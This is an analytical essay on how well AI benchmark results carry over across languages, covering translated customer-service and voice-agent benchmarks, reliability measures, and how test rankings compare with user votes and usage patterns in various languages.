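SEATauBench, which Nguyen and colleagues released in June 2026, adapts the English benchmark τ²-Bench. It has 278 tasks in retail, airline and telecoms customer service. Another model plays the customer, who might want to exchange a lamp for a cheaper one. The agent has to find the order, follow the shop's rules on exchanges and call the right tools. At the end, a program checks the database, and the agent gets credit only if the final state is correct.

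The team translated the tasks into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese, and tested three models in four settings:

| Setting | Conversation | Tool descriptions | Policies and database |
|---|---|---|---|
| English baseline | English | English | English |
| Conversation only | Target language | English | English |
| Tools only | English | Target language | English |
| Everything | Target language | Target language | Target language |

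The scoring has to work the same way in all of them. Suppose an Indonesian agent wants to list the orders that have arrived:

1. The agent reads the tool's description in Indonesian and picks the Indonesian word for "delivered" from the permitted values.
2. Before the tool runs, a program replaces that word with the English value that the database uses.
3. The tool runs exactly as it does in the English version.
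4. The program puts the result into Indonesian and passes it to the agent.
5. When the conversation ends, the program converts everything back to English values for scoring.

SEATauBench keeps order numbers, customer IDs and tool names the same in every language. All versions share one answer key, so the benchmark avoids errors like the Arabic answer that translated Cuba's Olympic code, CUB, as "lion cub". But the shop is also the same in every version, with only its policies translated. An agent that does well in the Thai version has shown that it can read Thai rules, but not that it knows how Thai shops usually handle returns.

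### What each change cost

Mean pass@1 was 0.62 in English and 0.61 when only the conversation was translated. It fell to 0.51 when everything was translated, ranging from 0.58 in Chinese to 0.45 in Thai.

Only two of the three models were tested with just the tools translated, and their mean score was 0.55. This is 7 points below the English mean for all three models, but the effect of translation is unclear because the missing model is not identified. In English, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.75, GPT-5-mini 0.66 and Qwen3-235B 0.45. If Kimi-K2.5 was missing, the other two averaged about 0.55 in English, so translating the tools made almost no difference. If Qwen3-235B was missing, the other two averaged about 0.70, so translation lowered the mean by about 15 points.

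Tool errors were too rare to explain most of the agents' failures. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classify the agents' mistakes. With everything translated, agents left out a required action about six times per 100 turns and broke a company guideline about as often, but they gave a tool a wrong value less than once per 100 turns. Tool errors had grown faster than the others, to nearly three times their English rate. The agents mainly had trouble completing long procedures and following the company's guidelines.

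Some of the 11-point drop may come from mistakes by the simulated customer, played by Qwen3-235B. If a simulated Thai customer asks for the wrong thing, the agent can fail the task even if its own Thai is good. Qwen3-235B made a critical error, meaning one that departed from the customer's aims or couldn't be undone, in 21% of English conversations and 23% to 31% of those with everything translated. For GPT-5-mini, the agent, the rate rose from 38% to between 42% and 52%.

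Translation errors are another possible cause, because the team ran the experiments before correcting the translations. A later audit found that in 2,849 of 14,890 order entries (19%), a product's name didn't match its name in the shop's catalogue. All three models did worst on the retail tasks once everything was in the target language, and Qwen3-235B's score on them fell from 0.59 in English to 0.25. But the mismatches can't be the whole explanation. Vietnamese had the most mismatches and Filipino the fewest, yet at least one model solved 91% of the retail tasks in Vietnamese, compared with 85% in Filipino. Native speakers also checked 1,004 translated passages and found only four errors serious enough to change a result.

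### The robustness ratio

A customer-service agent does similar tasks thousands of times, so a company needs to know whether it will succeed again on a task it has solved once. Nguyen and colleagues ran every task three times and calculated:

robustness ratio = (share of tasks solved in all three runs) / pass@1

An invented example with ten tasks shows what this adds to the pass rate:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
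|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 6 | 3 |
| Tasks solved in two runs | 0 | 4 |
| Tasks solved in one run | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks never solved | 4 | 2 |
| Pass@1 | 18/30 = 0.60 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Robustness ratio | 0.6/0.6 = 1.0 | 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 |

Both agents succeed in 60% of runs. Agent A always fails the same four kinds of task, so the company that uses it can send those tasks to human staff. With agent B, the company can't tell in advance which customers will have a problem.

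In SEATauBench, the average ratio was 0.66 in English, 0.64 with the conversation translated and 0.62 with everything translated. Thai had the lowest ratio with everything translated, at 0.55. Multiplying the ratio by pass@1 gives the approximate share of tasks that the agents solved every time. That share fell from 41% in English to 32% with everything translated, and to 25% in Thai.

That product is more useful to a buyer than the ratio alone, because an agent that solves only one task in ten has a perfect ratio if it solves the same tasks every time. With everything translated, Qwen3-235B had the highest ratio of the three models (0.63) and Kimi-K2.5 the lowest (0.59). But Kimi solved about 36% of the tasks in all three runs, while Qwen solved roughly a quarter at most, based on the published averages.

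### How well English results predicted the others

The correlations between English and the target languages were 0.90 to 0.96 for pass@1, but only 0.49 (Thai) to 0.88 (Chinese) for the robustness ratio. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that English pass@1 is a useful rough guide to average quality in these languages but a poor guide to reliability. The second claim goes beyond their evidence, because the lower correlations are between the robustness ratio in English and in the target language, and so don't show whether English pass@1 predicts reliability.

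Both sets of correlations are also very uncertain. Each has only nine data points, one for each combination of three models and three kinds of service. The usual 95% interval for the Thai figure comes from:

artanh(0.49) ± 1.96 / √(9 − 3) ≈ 0.54 ± 0.80

Converted back, that is a correlation between −0.26 and 0.87, so English robustness could be useless for predicting Thai robustness or quite a good guide to it. The ratio is also likely to be noisier than pass@1, because one unlucky failure in three runs stops a task from counting as solved every time, and noise lowers correlations.

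The higher correlations need caution too. Even for a correlation of 0.90, the interval extends down to about 0.59. The target-language scores are also averages over all the available settings, and including those where most of the text was still English probably brings the averages closer to the English scores.

Kimi-K2.5 had the highest pass@1 both in English and with everything translated, and the published scores imply that GPT-5-mini stayed second and Qwen3-235B third. A buyer who chose Kimi for its English score would have got the best of the three on average. On the fully translated retail tasks, though, GPT-5-mini scored 0.51 and Kimi 0.48, so a shop in Jakarta would have had little reason to prefer Kimi.

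Filipino was a better predictor than English in this sample. Its correlations with the other four languages were 0.94 to 0.99 for pass@1 and 0.85 to 0.94 for robustness. A company that can't test in all five could start with Filipino, but these correlations are calculated from the same nine data points.

### Voice agents

An agent on the telephone also has to hear the caller correctly and know when to speak, which is hard even in English. *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (QCon AI, 2026), a description of a conference talk, reports that GPT-5 solved 85% of 278 tasks in text. Leading voice agents solved 31% to 51% of the same tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio.

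*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, September 2026) extended that English voice benchmark to Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, supported the work. The benchmark has 50 tasks in each of the same three kinds of service. Five voice configurations attempted all 150 tasks in each of the six languages, including English, for a total of 4,500 calls. Two configurations used OpenAI's GPT, two used Google's Gemini and one used Grok. The two GPT configurations differed in how much they reasoned before answering, as did the two Gemini configurations.

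A language model wrote the caller's side of the conversation and a speech generator read it aloud. Native speakers helped adapt the callers to each language. In the Hindi version, Allison Reeves became Neha Gupta, one caller spoke a fast mixture of Hindi and English, and callers spelt out names with phrases such as "R for Rajdhani". The database had matching local names and phone numbers.

Average task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English, but it fell by 14.7 points in Korean and 8.4 in Mandarin. For the significance test, Ray and colleagues left out Grok and ran the other four configurations twice. The losses were then 18.8 points in Korean (95% interval 14.8 to 23.3) and 9.5 in Mandarin (6.0 to 13.4). The amount of available training text probably doesn't explain this pattern, because Mandarin has far more of it than Hindi.

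Grok completed the most tasks in every language, averaging 75.1%, followed by GPT with maximum reasoning at 55.7%. The English results therefore identified the model that completed the most tasks in the other languages too. But Grok's calls averaged 24.7 minutes, about twice as long as the others', and simulated callers don't hang up, whereas real ones might. Grok also had the lowest share of sentences that were both naturally worded and clearly spoken, at 52.3% across the five languages other than English. GPT had the highest share in four of those languages, and Gemini had the highest in Korean.

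### Hearing, record-keeping and reasoning

A voice agent may mishear a customer's name, hear it correctly but search for it incorrectly, or find the right record but misapply the refund policy. Only the last is a reasoning failure, the kind that English reasoning benchmarks could be expected to predict.

Ray and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in text, to see how much of the difficulty came from the tasks themselves. In Korean, these models completed 82.0% of the tasks, while the voice agents averaged 40.9%. This 41.1-point gap was the largest of any language, and the smallest was 16.8 points, in Spanish. Speech alone may not explain the whole gap, because the text models differed from those used for voice and didn't have to handle interruptions. But the 82% score shows that current models can follow these policies in Korean.

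Most of the problems in Korean and Mandarin arose when the agent tried to identify the caller. The GPT and Gemini agents found the exact customer record in 81% to 85% of English calls, 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and only 26% to 56% of Korean calls. One reason is that agents often swapped first and last names. A Korean caller named Kim Minjun gives the family name first, and if the agent enters Kim as the first name, the search finds nobody, even if the agent heard the name correctly. In Mandarin, this could happen even after the caller had correctly spelt the name in Latin letters. When callers explained which Chinese characters they meant, that created another mismatch, because the database was in Latin letters.

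The order of names isn't the only problem. Some telecoms callers identified themselves by phone number instead of name and date of birth. In Korean, agents completed 35.2% of the tasks with a phone number and 32.0% of those with a name. In Mandarin, they completed 33.6% with a phone number and 40.8% with a name. The comparison is rough because the two groups of callers had different tasks, but it gives no sign that avoiding names would close the gap.

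Changing the database also had no consistent effect. Ray and colleagues took 30 retail tasks and replaced the Latin-letter names in the records with names in the local script. GPT's score rose from 36.7% to 53.3% in Mandarin but fell from 63.3% to 36.7% in Hindi, while Gemini's scores didn't change in either language. Each agent attempted each task only once, so GPT's rise in Mandarin amounts to five more tasks.

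Agents also made timing errors. They answered late, missed a reply or failed to stop talking in 46.3% of Korean calls and 27.8% of English ones. They talked over the caller in 90.9% of Mandarin calls and 78.0% of English ones. Text benchmarks don't measure these errors in any language.

Mishearing is harder to isolate, partly because the usual measure of speech recognition can conceal it. Word error rate treats all words as equally important, but one wrong digit in an account number can end a call. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, compared two speech recognisers on 300 English recordings. Both got about 10% of words wrong. One preserved 87.3% of the exact values that mattered, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other 78.8%. If a call needs three such values and errors are independent, the chance of getting all three right is:

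0.873³ ≈ 0.67 for the first recogniser, and 0.788³ ≈ 0.49 for the second

Two speech recognisers that score the same on the standard English measure would therefore differ by about 18 points on such calls, even in English.

### A benchmark in which the order changed

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) introduced the software company ServiceNow's benchmark for voice agents in May. According to ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* (2026), the benchmark has 213 scenarios: 50 for an airline, 80 for an IT help desk and 83 for the personnel department of a healthcare employer. For other languages, ServiceNow adapts the names, email addresses, phone numbers and places. In the French version of one scenario, Marcus Chen becomes Éric Nicolas and has a French phone number.

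ServiceNow published results for nine languages on 2 December 2026 in Bogavelli's post *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (2026). Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026) gives the main figures. Le Fil IA is a French news site that publishes AI-written summaries without prior human review, so the details are less certain than those of τ-Multilingual. The two averages also appear in AI in Testing Daily's podcast notes, *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026).

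All six systems reportedly did worse outside English, losing an average of 17 points on accuracy, which covers whether the agent completed the task correctly, and 11 points on conversation quality. Accuracy fell by 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and 6 in German. Korean was therefore difficult in both benchmarks, although their scenarios differed.

Cartesia Managed Agents led in English with a score of 0.86 but scored only 0.32 in Japanese, behind Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking at 0.50. ElevenAgents fell from 0.79 in English to 0.26 in Japanese. With 213 scenarios, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so Gemini's lead of 0.18 over Cartesia in Japanese is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures are right, a Japanese airline that chose Cartesia for its English score would have a much worse agent than if it had chosen Gemini.

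Cartesia passed 86% of the scenarios in English but only 7% in all nine languages, and no system passed more than 12% in all nine. These low figures are less alarming than they sound, because a scenario counts only if the system passes it in every language. A system that passed 75% of scenarios in each language, with failures independent across languages, would pass all nine versions of a scenario only 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹). The nine-language figure matters to a company that needs one agent for nine countries, but not to one that operates only in Germany.

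ServiceNow had checked that at least one leading text model could solve each of the original English scenarios. The failures that AI in Testing Daily describes mostly involve hearing and record-keeping. In Japanese, the letter Q and the number 9 can both sound like "kyu", so an agent may write down a booking code incorrectly and look up the wrong one. Names in the local script also failed to match records in Latin letters, as Ray and colleagues had found in Mandarin.

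## Whether model rankings hold across languages and match the judgement of local users

In the voice tests, the agent that led in English was a poor choice for Japanese. But that comparison, like nearly all the others so far, is only between tests. If a Korean exam and a translated English exam rank models differently, researchers need Korean users' own judgements to learn which ranking those users would agree with.

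The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating, R, for each model. On the usual scale, the difference between two ratings gives the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and a lead of 35 points means it wins about 55%. Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, since a voter may like a well-written answer and miss an error in it. Visitors to a voting site may also differ from ordinary users.

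### Votes and test scores for 30 models

The most cited comparison comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They first screened about 370,000 papers published between 2021 and 2024, using a language model and then a manual check, and selected 2,024 that contained benchmarks in languages other than English. They left out tests of translation and programming.

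Most of the benchmarks in the survey (61.4%) were native, meaning their text was not translated. Human translators produced the text for 13.2%, and Google Translate produced it for 8.8%. But much of the original text came from sources that were easy to collect, with 17% from news and 13.3% from social media, compared with 4.5% from health and 3.8% from law. About two-thirds of the papers tested models only on classifying text or choosing an answer, and fewer than a quarter tested them only on writing one. English was the most common language in the benchmarks, even though the survey excluded those that were only in English.

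Wu and colleagues then ranked 30 models on eight of the most widely used tests in five languages, and compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's votes as of 30 December 2024. These are some of the rank correlations, with a Chinese exam-based test, CMMLU, added at the end:

| Test | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
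| ARC (school science) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions) | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| CMMLU (native exam questions) | 0.68 | | | | |

This table offers evidence for both reasoning tests and native tests. The mathematics and science tests agreed best with the votes in most of the languages, even though they were translations. But in Chinese, the native exam questions agreed with the votes much better than the translated ones (0.68 against 0.47 and 0.49). Wu and colleagues conclude that local benchmarks are crucial.

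That conclusion rests on one native test in one language. In the same column, translated mathematics and translated science both had higher correlations than the native exam, so the subject of a test mattered more than where its questions came from. The correlations are also uncertain: with 30 models, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and from 0.15 to 0.72 for Global-MMLU. The difference between them may be more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest, because the same models took both tests, but Wu and colleagues report neither margins of error nor the number of votes behind the correlations.

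They also argue that good translation matters, because Global-MMLU, which they describe as human-translated, did better than machine-translated MMLU in every language. The largest improvement was 0.03, which is too small to matter when choosing a model.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a school mathematics test predicts votes on letters and recipes because reasoning doesn't depend on language and is less affected by bad translation. However, the passage-continuation test HellaSwag reached 0.68 to 0.81 in the four European languages, even though it is hard to translate well.

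Another explanation is that strong models do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues criticise Wu's team for not allowing for this. The weak models in a list of 30 raise the correlation. But strong models should do well on MMLU too, and its correlations were low, so general strength can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison also doesn't show how well scores on English tests match the votes of people who write in Chinese, French, German, Spanish or Russian, which is the figure a buyer most needs. It covers scores on tests in those languages instead.

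### Models of similar strength

To remove the effect of general strength, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared only large open models of about the same level. They used Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes six entries. These are the rank correlations:

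| Test | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Translated AIME (competition mathematics) | Users' votes | −0.09 |
| *INCLUDE* (native exams) | Users' votes | −0.26 |
| Translated AIME | English AIME | 0.94 |
| *INCLUDE* | English MMLU-Pro | 0.83 |

The English scores predicted the scores in other languages very well, but neither the translated test nor the native one predicted the votes. Step-by-step reasoning raised the mathematics scores dramatically, but voters often liked the answers no better. The researchers read through Qwen3-235B's errors on translated AIME problems and found that most were faults of logic or calculation. None of the errors in French, Russian or Thai came from misunderstanding the question. For models this strong in languages this large, a translated mathematics test therefore mostly measures mathematical ability rather than command of the language.

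Six entries are too few to show that the native exams are useless. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.26 runs from −0.88 to 0.70, which includes the 0.68 that Wu's team found for CMMLU.

Skorobogat and colleagues propose a different test, in which a model translates an English passage into another language and back, and a judge model compares the result with the original. The judge deducts 1 point for a slight slip, 5 for a serious one and 25 for a critical one, and a passage passes if it scores at least 80. The test doesn't need a reference translation or a judge that reads the other language well. In seven widely used languages, the share of passages that passed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the votes. With six entries, this means the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring entries.

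This is the most promising result for anyone who wants a cheap test that matches users' preferences, but it comes from the test's designers. A model can also write clumsy Korean and still understand it, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a Korean reader would like the text.

The method also shows how rankings change in languages with less text. In a harder version, each passage goes through four languages before it returns to English. Three models were almost level in the chains of languages with plenty of text, but not in the chain through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic:

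| Model | Passed, average of three well-resourced chains (%) | Passed, African chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (with reasoning) | 89.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (with reasoning) | 89.5 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 60.0 |

Gemma, the smallest of the three models, performed best in the African chain's languages. The chain used 200 passages, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Gemma's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

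### The Basque arena

Chatbot Arena collects votes mainly in large languages. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) organised their own arena in the Basque Country for their paper *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*. Over 14 days, about 1,680 Basque speakers wrote requests and cast 12,890 votes. They judged the content and the language of each answer separately, because many models write poor Basque, and answered a third question if the two judgements conflicted. The organisers offered prizes for activity and banned people they identified as voting carelessly to win them.

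Sainz and colleagues compared the votes with test scores in Basque, English and Spanish. The average score on the Basque tests had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes. The average on the English tests had a positive but not statistically significant correlation, and the average on the Spanish tests had none. Some individual English and Spanish tests had strongly negative correlations, meaning that models with higher scores tended to get fewer votes.

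This is weaker evidence against the view that English scores carry over than it first appears, because the choice of models made it a very hard case for English tests. Of the 21 models, one was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and 17 were versions of it that the team had trained further in different ways, some on a large collection of Basque text. These 18 all started with much the same ability in English, so they differed mainly in their Basque.

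When the team started from the version of Llama that already followed instructions, the training improved its Basque but made its English and Spanish worse. Among those models, a lower English score was a sign of more Basque training, and users preferred the models with more of it. The study is better evidence about models adapted to one language, for which English scores are a poor guide for buyers, than about a company's choice between Claude and GPT. Neither of those developers gave up English performance to improve Basque.

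The tests that agreed best with the votes included four that people had written in Basque: exams, general-knowledge questions, a language test and BertaQA, a set of questions with a section on local culture. The local section of BertaQA predicted the votes about as well in English translation as in Basque, probably because these models had learned both the local facts and the language from the same Basque text.

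Even the Basque tests didn't identify the users' favourite:

| Model | Average on Basque tests (%) | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 1188 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.5 | 1153 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, adapted to Basque | 77.5 | 1141 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapted to Basque | 62.4 | 1050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 50.8 | 722 |

Claude beat GPT-4o on every Basque test in this average, but users preferred GPT-4o, and the 90% intervals of their user ratings don't overlap. GPT-4o's 35-point lead corresponds to about 55% of the votes, so the disagreement between the tests and the users is small and barely affects the rank correlation.

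The test scores also didn't reflect an improvement that users noticed. In models that started from the instruction-following version of Llama, adding example instructions and answers to the training raised ratings by nearly 100 points but barely changed test scores. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so they couldn't show whether a model gave a helpful reply.

### Native tests against translated ones

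Most languages have no arena, so researchers often use a native test as the standard instead. This comparison shows whether a cheaper test ranks models in the same order as the native one, but not whether users would agree with either ranking.

Thellmann and colleagues compared rankings of 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For each of seven native tests, they used Kendall's τ to measure how closely its ranking matched the one from DeepL's translation of MMLU into the same language. If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.89 therefore means that the tests agree on about 94% of pairs, and a τ of 0.51 means about 75%.

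| Native test | Language | τ with translated MMLU | Models in both top fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional exams | Swedish | 0.89 | 5 |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 5 |
| *INCLUDE* | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 |
| Broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4 |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 3 |
| *INCLUDE* | Estonian | 0.72 | 3 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 0.51 | 3 |

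Agreement was high for exams, whose subjects overlap with MMLU's. It was lowest for SwedishFacts, which covers people and events specific to Sweden. SwedishFacts is also the only test in which models write their own answers, so either the subject or the format could explain the low agreement. The Norwegian quiz and the Danish tests also have a lot of local content, but they agreed fairly well with translated MMLU.

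As in Wu's comparison, strong models may simply have done well on both the translated and native tests. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score still helped to predict the native one after accounting for each model's size and reading score in that language. It clearly did for four of the seven native tests, less reliably for two, and not for SwedishFacts.

The translated score still improved the prediction for six of the seven after accounting for each model's score on the original English MMLU. A buyer in Stockholm who already knows a model's English MMLU score can therefore learn more from the Swedish translation, at least about how the model would do on Swedish exams.

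*FILBENCH* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 12 kinds of task in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano. The models' rankings had correlations of 0.57 to 0.76 with their rankings on other Southeast Asian tests. The closest match was SeaExam, a set of exam questions that contains no Philippine language, which agreed with FilBench better than Batayan, a test in Filipino, did. Sharing a language doesn't by itself make one test the best predictor of rankings on another, though Miranda and colleagues don't state how many models each comparison covers, and a few models could change which test matches best.

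Within FilBench, results varied greatly by type of task. SEA-LION v3 70B, a model adapted to Southeast Asian languages, scored 76.8% on cultural knowledge, slightly above GPT-4o's 73.3%. On translation, the only writing task, GPT-4o scored 46.5 and SEA-LION 24.0. Someone who chose between the two models by their cultural knowledge scores would therefore pick the one that was worse at writing Filipino.

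Some of the ranking may also reflect how models handled the format. GPT-4o-mini came last overall, behind models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. But on one set of translations, its score rose from 12.1 to 51.7 when the prompt included one worked example, so the low score had more to do with the instructions than with its ability in Filipino.

*HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, describes a leaderboard that includes both native and translated Arabic tests. ArabicMMLU takes its questions from school exams in North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf, while another test is a human translation of the English MMLU. Arabic.AI LLM-X came first on the translated test and on five others, but not on ArabicMMLU, so a buyer choosing the top model would have picked a different one depending on which of the two tests they used.

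This is weak evidence that the two kinds of test disagree. A change in first place reveals little about the rest of the ranking. A bug had also removed the accompanying text from some ArabicMMLU questions. Mai and colleagues reported in June 2026 that fixing it had slightly changed some scores, but their account of the results still refers to the earlier version. Arabic.AI, whose model ranked first, helped produce the leaderboard. The team switched off step-by-step reasoning and left out models that can't work without it, so the ranking doesn't reflect the way many people now use the strongest models.

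### What people ask for

Coding and mathematics scores matter more to people who use models for those tasks. To find out how common these uses are, Wu and colleagues took 10,000 requests in each of six languages from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had a model sort them into categories. Writing was the largest category in every language, at 30% to 45%. Programming ranged from 6% in German to 17% in Russian, and mathematics from 3% to 7%. Together, programming and mathematics made up at most about 13% of the German requests and 24% of the Russian ones.

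The sample comes from sites that people use largely for research, so it may not represent ordinary users. Newer company figures cover far more people but usually divide them by country, not language. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) is an exception, and reports that by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

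Local users' requests are probably not mostly about code. Worldwide, people use ChatGPT mainly for practical guidance, writing and finding information, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In some countries, they now also use it heavily for images and other media, which account for more than one message in ten in Brazil and Colombia. English coding benchmarks don't measure how well models handle these media requests.

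India is the clearest case of a country where programming matters more. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that coding questions there are nearly three times the global median. But almost two-thirds of Indian messages are unrelated to work, and of those, over a third are requests for practical guidance and nearly a fifth are about writing.

These figures understate technical work because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the source for its regular usage statistics, leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool. If a programmer spends all day in Codex and asks ChatGPT for one recipe, the data include only the recipe request.

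By contrast, software engineering was the most common use of Claude in almost every country in September 2025, according to Anthropic (2025), and coding still made up 35% of use in February 2026, according to The Decoder. In India, computer and mathematical tasks made up 45.2% of use, according to Outlook Business' *India Becomes Second-Largest Claude.ai Market*. Vietnam was next at 42.1%, and Egypt's share was 39.2%, according to a copy of Anthropic's India brief on a Brazilian website. Brazilians, however, used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average.

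Anthropic also found that coding tends to make up a larger share of Claude use in countries with lower use per person. India fits this pattern. It is Claude's second-largest market, but Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026) places it 98th of 116 countries when adjusted for population. Programmers may be among the first to adopt such tools. If so, the share of coding will fall as others join. There are signs of a similar change in India's use of ChatGPT, where messages about work outnumbered the rest until early 2025.

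People in a country with a high share of coding may not write their requests in the local language. Many programmers in Hyderabad work in English, and for them an English coding benchmark is close to the real task. The figures by country don't distinguish them from programmers who write in Telugu.
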